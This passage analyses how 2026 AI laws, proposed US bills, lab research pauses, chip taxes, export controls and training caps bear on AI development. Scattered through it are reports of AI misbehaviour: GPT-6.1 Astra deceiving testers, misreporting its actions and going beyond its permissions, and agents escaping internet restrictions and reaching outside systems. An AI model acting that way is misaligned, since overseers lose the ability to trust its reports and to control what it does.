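China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, contain the clearest exemption for research. They apply to companies that provide generative AI services to the public in mainland China, and Article 2 exempts organisations that research, develop or use the technology without doing so. A Chinese laboratory could use a new model to write all its research code without falling under the measures, however capable the model was.

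The measures do impose duties on training, such as using data from lawful sources, but only on companies that provide a service. A separate Chinese regulation, which took effect in December 2023, requires ethics review of some research, including work on algorithms that could mobilise public opinion. The research itself triggers the review, though the purpose is to prevent unethical projects rather than to control how quickly models improve.

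### Federal proposals in the United States

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December 2026, as Keith (2026) noted in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The federal proposals draw the line between development and deployment in very different places.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. But Kwon and Casper interpret the bill as letting officials enforce this only by banning deployment, which it defines as giving access "outside the custody of the developer".

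In an executive order signed on June 2, 2026, President Trump asked laboratories to voluntarily give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before a wider release. A company that plans no wider release has no reason to take part. *Free to Build*, from the newsletter aicentral, cites reports that an earlier version allowed 90 days for review and that the administration shelved it after lobbying by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

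Two days after the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States would have kept their general laws and their authority over what happens at or after deployment, as Hendrix (2026) explains in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Trahan's office said the draft would override, among other laws, a California law on disclosing training data, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

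Under this draft, a state could still have punished a hospital for misusing a model, but it could not have limited the size of a training run. States would have lost the most direct way to slow frontier research but could have kept rules that slow adoption. The draft also contained federal duties for large developers, including incident reports, so the newsletter goes too far when it concludes that Washington's approach is to regulate how people use AI and leave its construction to the builders. That conclusion does describe what the draft would have left to the states.

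Opponents thought three years was too long for states to wait. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah. The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. Eleven of these had cleared the House Science Committee by September, but none had reached a full House vote. The safety rules went into another bill, the FRONTIER Act.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, covers much more of what happens before release. A company would become a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. "Deploy" still means making a model available to a third party, and the public report on a new model is still due only then. But a large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without registering. It would also have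 to send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use at least every three months, unless the two agreed on another schedule.

Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess how they control catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. The assessors could ask for unredacted records and speak to staff, and they would report at least every six months. Judging by its accounts, Anthropic would almost certainly have met both thresholds by mid-2026.

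The bill's emergency power is its most important provision for the pace of research. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's "development, deployment, or internal use" if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office adds that a final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding, and that violations could cost up to $10 million each per day. By default, an order would also apply to later versions of the model and to new models trained largely on its output, so a company could not escape it by copying the model.

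The Secretary could use this power to stop a training run, but only if the risk involved more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model would also have to help with a weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. A model that doubled the speed of its developer's research would not meet this definition unless officials also found such a danger.

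The bill was still changing in December. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, had asked for language on containing AI systems after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. The attack happened during a test, before any release. On November 19, Trahan outlined a revised bill that would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. It would override only state laws weaker than its own rules, whereas the July version would have overridden stronger ones too.

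*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require audits and disclosure when a company's AI helps to develop its own successors with few people involved, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Of the proposals described here, this is the only one aimed at AI research automation. Officials would learn more about how a laboratory uses its models, but an audit alone would not slow the laboratory down. Trahan had not published the full text, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

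Anthropic has proposed its own bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the policy framework behind it would cover developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose research spending on AI exceeds $1 billion a year. Outside evaluators would regularly review each company and its models. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and the thresholds for deaths and damage would be nearly the same as in the FRONTIER Act.

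The published descriptions don't make clear whether the judge could stop internal research. Baker Botts, a law firm, refers to blocking a model's "release or use", while a company spokesperson quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* mentioned only "dangerous deployments". The draft would bar every other agency from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act in an emergency and hear the company afterwards. Anthropic's version would require the government to persuade a judge before anything stopped, which would benefit Anthropic because the law would regulate it.

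Two other plans were at an early stage. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz had drafted a bill on catastrophic risks. Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed federal charters for AI companies, with high-risk systems tested in isolated government facilities before release.

| Law or proposal | Main triggers | A model used only inside its developer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
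| EU AI Act | Placing on the market, putting into service | Arguably covered, with exemptions for research | In force for general-purpose models since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Release, "extensive" internal use, regular reporting dates | Covered, mainly by reporting duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, plus registration before development | Covered if connected to New York | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
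| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit date | Audited as far as the law's safeguards apply to it | Enacted, with audits from 2028 |
| China's 2023 measures | Offering a service to the public | Exempt | In force |
| June 2026 executive order | Planned wider release | Not covered | Voluntary |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Development and release | Duty to share information, but no way to enforce it | Not passed |
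| Obernolte-Trahan draft | Development for federal rules, deployment for state rules | Closed to state rules on development | Split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act | Training, internal use, release | Covered, with emergency powers | In committee, under revision |
| Anthropic's draft | Company size, imminent catastrophic risk | Open to outside review; court's power unclear | Private draft |

Federal bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but the president will be a Republican, so the scope and timing of any law are uncertain, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) points out.

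### Testing the laws on a model that its developer never releases

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the rules on internal deployment. The scope of the rules is often unclear. Companies assess models at particular moments, although internal models can change continuously. Regulators also lack the information to know which internal models exist and what they can do.

Suppose a Californian company sells its older models but keeps its best one for its own staff. That best model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and now writes 80% of the company's research code.

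By any ordinary reading, this company uses the model extensively, so SB 53 should require a review. But the company decides when its use became extensive, and the model may have written 5% of the code in its first week and 40% by its second month. Under the EU's Act, coverage could depend on where the staff who use the model work. If engineers in a European office use it, the Act probably covers the company. If only Californian staff have access and the company sends none of the model's output to Europe, the Act may not apply even under the broad readings in the Apollo memorandum. The company might therefore avoid the Act by moving a few engineers, which costs far less than delaying a frontier model.

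The company can also change the model long before the next report is due. Cursor trained a new version of its coding agent every five hours. At that rate, a company would make more than 400 versions between two quarterly summaries. SB 53 lets the company set its own criteria for which changes require disclosure, so it could treat each version as a small update even if together they made the model far more capable. The EU Code gives more specific reasons to reassess a model, such as new tools or more computing power for running it, but the company still decides whether the changes have undermined its earlier safety case.

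The lack of information about models used only inside a company is the hardest gap to close. Journalists and customers can't test such a model as they can a product. The summaries California receives contain the company's conclusions but not the data behind them. The engineers who use the model every day know a great deal about it, but SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only staff responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. The Risk Evaluation Act would let officials demand the weights, but they would first need to know which company to ask. New York's registration helps them find the company but doesn't list its models.

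The FRONTIER Act would do better in this case if the company were large enough to need outside assessors, who could see its records and question its staff. But to count as a large developer under the bill, a company and its affiliates need revenue above $50 million as well as at least $1 billion in development spending over three years. A laboratory funded entirely by investors would therefore avoid registration and the regular summaries, however much it spent. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, and the Secretary could still issue an emergency order against it. SB 53's revenue test has a similar weakness. The framework behind Anthropic's bill avoids it because research spending alone is enough to bring a company under the rules.

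Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a model does, for example whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive systems. This would cover the model in this case, but regulators would still depend on the company to describe how it uses the model. It would be easier to check a rule under which duties begin once a company has used a set total amount of computing power to run an internal model. But that rule would cover some harmless models that do a lot of routine work, and it could miss a dangerous one that does very little.

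### The case for exempting research

Lawmakers give several reasons for leaving research alone. According to Recital 25 of the EU's Act, the law should "respect freedom of science" and not undermine research and development. American legislators more often mention competition. Trahan said her draft with Obernolte would address threats from AI "without smothering American innovation", and its Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin warned against falling behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. US rules on research could also face constitutional challenges.

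Houchin's point supports one national rule rather than no rule, since a single federal law on training would also remove the patchwork of state laws. The industry's economic argument does too. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. Even if the estimate is right, it is mostly a reason to avoid slowing AI's use in the economy and has little bearing on whether to regulate frontier research.

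A better argument is that researchers often don't know what a model can do until they have trained it, so requiring them to describe its risks in advance may lead them to guess. Kwon and Casper accept that overly broad rules could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments. They also accept that companies have real trade secrets in their training methods and tests, which could leak if regulators collected them carelessly.

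These concerns are strongest for universities and small companies, which have few lawyers and rarely train models near the frontier. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act already exempts most of them. A company that spends billions of dollars on its next product can more easily afford the paperwork. Secrecy is a harder problem, but Kwon and Casper note that American regulators already place inspectors inside nuclear plants and require drug companies to submit detailed trial plans before testing begins.

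## What blocked releases and paused research did in 2026

In June 2026, the US government cut off access to two of Anthropic's models for almost three weeks. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their research. These interruptions offer a limited test of the two positions. If progress comes mainly from internal research, a blocked release should hardly delay the next model, while a pause in training should delay it by up to the length of the pause. If research depends on customers, a blocked release should also delay the next model, but only once the lost money and feedback begin to slow research.

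### The government order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, three days after Fable 5 went on sale. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mondaq, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for every customer.

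The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get Fable 5 to find software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic tested several weaker models and found that they could identify the same flaws. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 went back on sale on July 1.

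A US official confirmed the order, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Export controls on AI had previously applied mostly to chips and other hardware, and according to Mondaq, this order was the first to use them to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

The order also applied inside the laboratory. Anthropic's statement lists "foreign national Anthropic employees" among the people the order covered, and Fortune (2026) reported the same scope. Foreign researchers at Anthropic therefore lost the right to use the company's newest models at work, and to that extent the order limited research as well as sales.

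The order's effect on research was probably small. It named only two models, and Anthropic said that access to its others would continue, so a foreign researcher could apparently still use Mythos Preview, which was almost as capable. As Anthropic described it, the order also didn't forbid training. A similar order on a model still in training could do far more damage, because foreign engineers might have to stop working on it. Anthropic didn't mention its own research in either of its statements, so nobody outside the company knows how much time its staff lost.

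The order ended too soon to test whether research depends on customers. Anthropic kept selling its older models and had large cash reserves, so eighteen days without Fable 5 could not have forced it to cut research for lack of money.

The order did harm some customers. Legion, a legal technology company, sued the government over it after its Canadian teams lost access. This fits the view that rules on access can disrupt the use of AI without much affecting its development.

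Preparing a release can also take people away from other work. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from various teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards. If a government required stronger safeguards before every release, it could slow research by taking up the time of researchers and engineers, even if the rule didn't cover research. If it banned releases instead, the company might need fewer people working on safeguards.

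According to press reports cited by Mondaq, the government took a gentler approach with OpenAI, asking it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and start with a small group of approved organisations. Such a request delays access for some customers, but there is no sign in those reports that it affected OpenAI's training.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October and build into ChatGPT and Codex. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It misreported its actions in some of them, and it tended to go beyond the task it had permission for without asking.

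Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI scrapped the release because the model fell short of safety standards. Whether OpenAI cancelled or only postponed the release affects what the public can buy, but either way the company had already developed the model and knew how to build it.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. This suggests that a model can fall short of that bar and still be useful inside the company, though OpenAI did not say whether its staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra. Work on the series continued, and by November OpenAI's researchers were describing where the ideas behind a GPT-6.2 Astra had come from.

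The research position predicts this result, but the result is only weak evidence for it. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it kept its customers. The faults that stopped the release also gave its researchers something to fix, and a company that expects to sell the next version has a strong incentive to keep working on it. A law that also banned selling the next version might have had a different effect.

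### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI had already withdrawn one model from its own staff earlier in the year, after it ignored instructions during testing. The public never had access to the model, and Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points out that no law required the company to act. An OpenAI employee wrote that colleagues had taken down "a well loved system" for further testing "at expense to internal acceleration". OpenAI later improved its safeguards and gave the model back to staff.

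The remark supports the idea that internal deployment speeds up research, but it is one employee's opinion, without measurements. OpenAI did not disclose the model's behaviour until at least ten weeks after the event, and other laboratories may have interrupted internal work in 2026 without disclosing it.

A security incident in July led to a much larger interruption. On July 20, OpenAI shut down the service that runs models' programs in isolated compartments during training, and later restored it with tighter restrictions. It also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. Engineers then reviewed the affected projects one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

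On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It gave no exact dates, but its later figures suggest that the pause fell between July 20 and August 6. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as Fortune (2026) reported at the time.

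The largest planned run took longer to restart. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this run was for future versions of Astra and resumed on August 28, once new security requirements were in place. If the hold began on July 20, it lasted about five and a half weeks. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1.

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how long the delays were. A company that wants credit for caution may be tempted to exaggerate these effects, but OpenAI also published some figures on how it used its chips.

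### Where the chips went

Compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply after July 20. Until August 6, most of the remaining Astra runs were tests of the new safety and security measures, so most of the compute still used on Astra was not going toward making it more capable.

On August 7, OpenAI further restricted Astra because of early evidence that the model might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. Staff could run it only in more secure research systems. Over the following week, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, while the number for other models rose by 17.2%. According to OpenAI, that rise offset about 85% of the fall.

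The size of the whole shift follows from these percentages. Let A be the GPUs that Astra had before the restrictions and B those of the other models. Then

0.172B = 0.85 × 0.592A

which makes B about 2.9 times A. Astra's share of the GPUs in these workloads therefore fell from about a quarter to about a tenth within a week, but the total fell by only about 2%.

This is the best published evidence of what happens when a company restricts one model but not others. The chips kept running, and researchers told the company they had found other uses for them. A government that restricted work on a single dangerous model should expect the same response.

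The restrictions may still have set back OpenAI's research. The comparison starts in early August, after the steep fall in July, so it doesn't show that total compute for reinforcement learning had recovered. Researchers had been using those chips for Astra because they thought that was the best use for them, so the experiments they ran instead were presumably less valuable to them. But some of those experiments will have helped later Astra models, since laboratories routinely test ideas on smaller models first.

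OpenAI's number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, while the largest run was on hold. This makes a general collapse of research very unlikely. But the measure counts small and large experiments equally, and if people who couldn't run anything dropped out of the count, the average could rise even though the laboratory was doing less.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, six days after it restarted the large run. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company built the model on its largest training run so far, with more than 100,000 GPUs. Most of that training must have come before the pause, so the prompt release doesn't show that the pause did no harm. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and any further delay from the pause would appear in later models.

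A permanent safety requirement can slow research more than a short, highly publicised stop. The new safeguards may eventually take more compute than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the inference it monitors. If the company had to fit both into a fixed number of chips, the monitored work would get about 83% (1/1.2) of the compute it had before. Over a year, it would lose about two months' worth, compared with two weeks for the pause. The estimate covers only monitored inference, and the overhead varies a lot between workloads.

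### The September pause

OpenAI stopped a training run on September 20 after an agent got around its internet restrictions. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the company then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. It would resume after confirming that the gap was closed and testing the system further.

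OpenAI's September pause was much broader than the one in the summer. The ban on inference with tools stopped researchers from using those models as agents to write code or run experiments, so the pause affected internal deployment as well as training. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报, states that ChatGPT and the service for outside programmers ran normally throughout. In June, by contrast, the government had taken models away from customers but left most of Anthropic's research alone.

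OpenAI said it resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The 11 days are counted from the first stopped run. OpenAI announced the wider pause on September 25, so the full restrictions may have lasted as little as six days. The company disclosed the restart only on October 23, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

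OpenAI planned a new run with more measures to keep the model on task, rather than restarting the run in which the incident happened. It therefore probably lost some of the work done on the old run. The company has not said how much compute that run had used, so the loss can't be estimated.

Staff use of agents recovered quickly. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of agent time a day at customer prices. By October, the figure was about four times as high. Some of the increase could come from more expensive models, but researchers evidently did not rely on agents less after a few days without the best ones.

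### Anthropic's pauses and its delayed training run

Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and some higher-risk training after its models got into outside systems during tests. In an August 31 post, it described the training pause as lasting several weeks. The Chinese newspaper also reports that Anthropic froze the setup of some reinforcement learning environments, paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work.

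Those engineers came from the product teams, so customers may have seen slower improvements to Anthropic's products. Unlike OpenAI, the company has not published figures on where its chips went. All its work uses one pool of chips, so it could have moved the idle ones to other research or to serving customers.

According to The Indian Express, Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus that it had also postponed the initial training of an advanced new model by more than a month while it improved its protection against theft. The company acknowledged that stronger safeguards can delay new models and hurt its competitive position.

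This interruption is the most likely of the year's to have delayed a frontier model by a known amount. Anthropic lost a month in which it would otherwise have been training the new model, and a late start to pretraining tends to push back every later stage. The finished model could still be delayed by less than a month, because researchers can improve the training data or test another change to the model's design while they wait, and the company may have more chips by the time training starts.

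### Who stopped what

No government is known to have ordered a laboratory to stop research or training in 2026. The Commerce Department's order came closest because it covered foreign employees, but it restricted who could use two finished models. The executive order of June 2 ruled out mandatory licences or permits for AI models. Transformer notes that under California's law, the governor cannot compel a company to act on a worrying report about internal use. In October the Federal Trade Commission formally demanded information from Anthropic about the safety and security of its products, among other subjects. The demand does not require Anthropic to stop any work, though the company warned investors that the resulting scrutiny could delay launches.

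| Interruption | Who decided | What stopped | What continued | Length | Known effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June 12 | US Commerce Department | Customers' access and foreign employees' use | Other Claude models | 18 days until the controls ended | No figures |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 28 | OpenAI | Planned October release | Work on the Astra series | Open-ended | None visible |
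| Unreleased OpenAI model, first half of 2026 | OpenAI | Staff use | Other models | Unknown | Slower work, according to one employee |
| Reinforcement learning, after July 20 | OpenAI | Training of the latest models intended for deployment | Smaller runs and other research | Two weeks | Sharp fall in this kind of compute |
| Largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI | A run for future Astra versions | Smaller runs | Until August 28 | Delay of unknown size |
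| Astra restrictions, from August 7 | OpenAI | Many Astra workloads | Work on other models | Varied by workload | Most of the freed GPUs moved to other models |
| Most capable models, from September 20 | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and inference with tools | ChatGPT and outside programmers' access | 6 to 11 days | One run abandoned |
| Higher-risk training, summer | Anthropic | Some reinforcement learning and cybersecurity tests | Other training | Several weeks | No figures |
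| New model's initial training | Anthropic | Start of pretraining | No details published | More than a month | Later start for that model |

The companies chose nearly all of these interruptions and could decide when to stop, which work to exempt and when to restart. A company is more likely to pause when a delay would do it little harm. It can also prioritize the projects that a delay would hurt most, as OpenAI did when it moved safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first. A government order with a fixed date and no exemptions could do more damage in the same two weeks. By late September, Dario Amodei had also publicly called for a slower pace, so the companies had some reason to want their pauses noticed.

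### A few weeks against a yearly trend

Even a complete stop of a few weeks would be hard to see in the usual measures of progress. Frontier models have been gaining about 14 to 16 points a year on capability indexes, or roughly 0.3 points a week. A laboratory that made no progress for two weeks would fall behind by about 0.6 points, and after five and a half weeks it would be about 1.6 points behind. Both losses are smaller than the 2.4-point difference between Mythos Preview and its successor on Anthropic's index, where the two models' error ranges overlap.

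A yearly average would not help much either. A laboratory that normally gains 15 points a year would gain about 13.6 if it lost five full weeks. That drop is smaller than the gap between Epoch AI's and OpenAI's estimates of the recent yearly trend, so the choice of index or starting date could hide the whole effect.

The timing of releases makes the problem worse. Companies release major models months apart, so public evidence of progress arrives in jumps, and a model released soon after a pause may have been mostly trained before the pause began. The delay might show up in the next model, but by then the laboratory will have more chips and better agents. Those could make up for the lost weeks, but that wouldn't mean the pause had no effect.

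There is no good comparison case, because OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted training during the summer and neither can show how fast the other would have gone without a pause. During its September pause, OpenAI also announced that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. If its next model is late, outsiders will not be able to tell how much of the delay came from the lost release, the halted training or the extra safety work.

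No blocked release is known to have stopped any training, whereas the research pauses stopped it by definition. This supports the view that progress comes from research inside the laboratories, at least over a few weeks. We can infer almost nothing from it about a long ban on sales, because no frontier company lost most of its revenue in 2026 or had to warn its investors that it might.

A company could produce much better evidence from its next pause by publishing its best internal model's scores every week, from well before the pause until several months after it. It would also need to report how much compute it used for each kind of research, since a laboratory that needed twice as many chips to keep up its pace was still hindered by the pause. OpenAI's figures on GPU allocation are a start, but they cover only reinforcement learning and don't measure what researchers learned from using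 the chips.

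## Limits on chips and computing power

People who think AI advances mainly inside the laboratories often want governments to limit compute, because research and serving users take the same chips. The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* explains that most calculations in both training and inference can run in parallel, which AI chips do particularly efficiently. A limit on a company's chips can therefore slow its research even if it never releases a model.

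Chips are also easier to find than ideas. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) report in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and that frontier training takes thousands of chips. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips. Scher (2026) names TSMC, Intel, SMIC and Samsung in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. Both works come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe.

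### How long a chip tax would delay progress

In the thread under Barnett's 2022 post, the estimate that a GPU tax would buy only months assumed a worldwide rate of 100%.

Suppose AI companies have a fixed budget for chips, and a tax at rate t raises the price. Their money now buys 1/(1 + t) as many chips. If the compute in the largest training runs would otherwise double every D months, the companies reach any given size of run later by

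delay = D × log₂(1 + t)

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At fivefold growth, it doubles about every 5.2 months (12 ÷ log₂5). A 100% tax on chips halves the number the companies can buy, which sets them back one doubling, or about 5.2 months.

| Tax rate | Chips the same budget buys | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 1.7 months |
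| 100% | 50% | 5.2 months |
| 300% | 25% | 10.3 months |
| 400% | 20% | 1 year |
| 2,400% | 4% | 2 years |

Someone in the thread asked what tax would delay AI by even one year. By this formula, the tax would have to be 400%. The delay would not grow afterwards, because compute would keep increasing at the same rate from a lower starting point.

The real delay could be shorter or longer. A data centre also needs buildings and electricity, so if chips made up 60% of its cost, a 100% tax on them would raise the total by only 60% and cause a delay of about three and a half months. Companies might also spend more to make up for the tax, but a heavy tax could lead investors to put less money into AI.

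A government could also keep raising the tax. If the tax doubled the price of a chip every year, training compute would grow 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, and five years' worth of growth would take almost nine years. By then, a chip would cost more than 400 times its untaxed price. Rationing chips would probably be simpler than imposing a tax that high.

The formula covers only the size of training runs, so it leaves out how having fewer chips for experiments would slow progress in algorithms. And some participants thought a delay of a few months was worth having anyway.

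The most serious objection in the thread was that a tax applies only in the countries that adopt it. Companies elsewhere could design a chip purely for AI, which is simpler than a GPU, and sell it untaxed. One commenter cited Bitmain, which designed cryptocurrency-mining chips and had moved into AI. But a new designer still needs access to one of the few factories that can make advanced chips.

In January 2026, President Trump announced a 25% US tariff on advanced AI chips, with exemptions for goods that support the domestic supply chain, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Even without exemptions, the tariff would delay training runs by less than two months.

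### Export controls

Export controls determine who can get chips. Before November 2026, the United States required a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries. It also required one to send them to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, wherever those companies operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

In January, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased its policy on exports of advanced chips to China. It had previously refused licences by default, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. It now decides case by case on Nvidia's H200 and similar chips if the exporter meets certain security requirements, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). On May 31, BIS confirmed that foreign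 subsidiaries of Chinese companies still need licences for advanced chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026).

None of this stopped a Chinese company from renting chips that someone else had installed in Malaysia. A rule that took effect on November 19 is meant to close this gap. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies from China or other restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 H100s for each data centre or group of linked data centres. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

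At 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to carry out 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. They could carry out 10²⁴ in about 39 days. The rule therefore leaves Chinese researchers enough rented computing for many experiments, but not for a frontier training run in one place.

The November rule also puts pressure on new chip designers. Factories and packaging companies need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips if the designer is not on an approved or authorised list, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This partly addresses the concern about a company like Bitmain, though Washington has little power over the Chinese chipmaker SMIC.

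Export controls can slow Chinese laboratories, but they don't limit how many chips OpenAI or Anthropic can use at home. If chips are scarce, the controls may leave more for American companies. They affect the pace at the frontier only if the leading laboratory is in a restricted country or if American laboratories feel less need to hurry. The controls would matter more if the United States also limited its own laboratories, because they would make it harder for research to move abroad.

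### Thresholds and caps on training

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 53 and the proposed FRONTIER Act triggers duties but doesn't limit the size of a model. A company that fulfils those duties can train a model ten or a hundred times larger, so the threshold slows research only as much as the duties do.

A cap forbids training above a certain size. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in SB 53. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Further training of models that existed before the treaty would be capped at 10²³ operations.

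Companies had already released several models above the 10²⁴ limit by 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, and they describe their numbers as guesses.

To enforce the cap, governments would locate existing AI chips and keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in monitored facilities. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s could complete a run of 10²² operations in 18 days, but would need five years for 10²⁴. Someone hiding a cluster just below the limit could therefore do small experiments, but an illegal large run would take too long to be practical.

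The United States and China would lead the treaty, and both would have to agree before its council could act. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They admit that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence in 2025 to sign such a treaty. A staged version of their proposal would start with transparency measures, but its later stages would still need more trust or inspection than exists today.

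The treaty would allow companies to keep serving existing models but require laboratories to stop making more capable ones, so it would be close to the reverse of a ban on releases.

### Telling research from serving

A cap that spares products has to distinguish research from serving users, though both run on the same chips. One approach is to make chips that are good only at inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), another MIRI work, rates this as moderately feasible within one to four years, but warns that people could probably use some of today's inference chips for training without much effort.

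Other researchers have tried to recognise training from the electricity a chip uses. During training, a chip processes some text, works backwards to find how each weight contributed to the errors, and then updates the weights. When a model answers a question, the chip does only the first step. The update is especially easy to recognise because the chip spends much of it waiting for its memory and draws less power.

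In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples of training, inference and non-AI work, using 17 language models. Their program identified the type of work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. An outside probe has an advantage over the chip's own sensors because the company running the chip controls the software that reads those sensors and could falsify the results.

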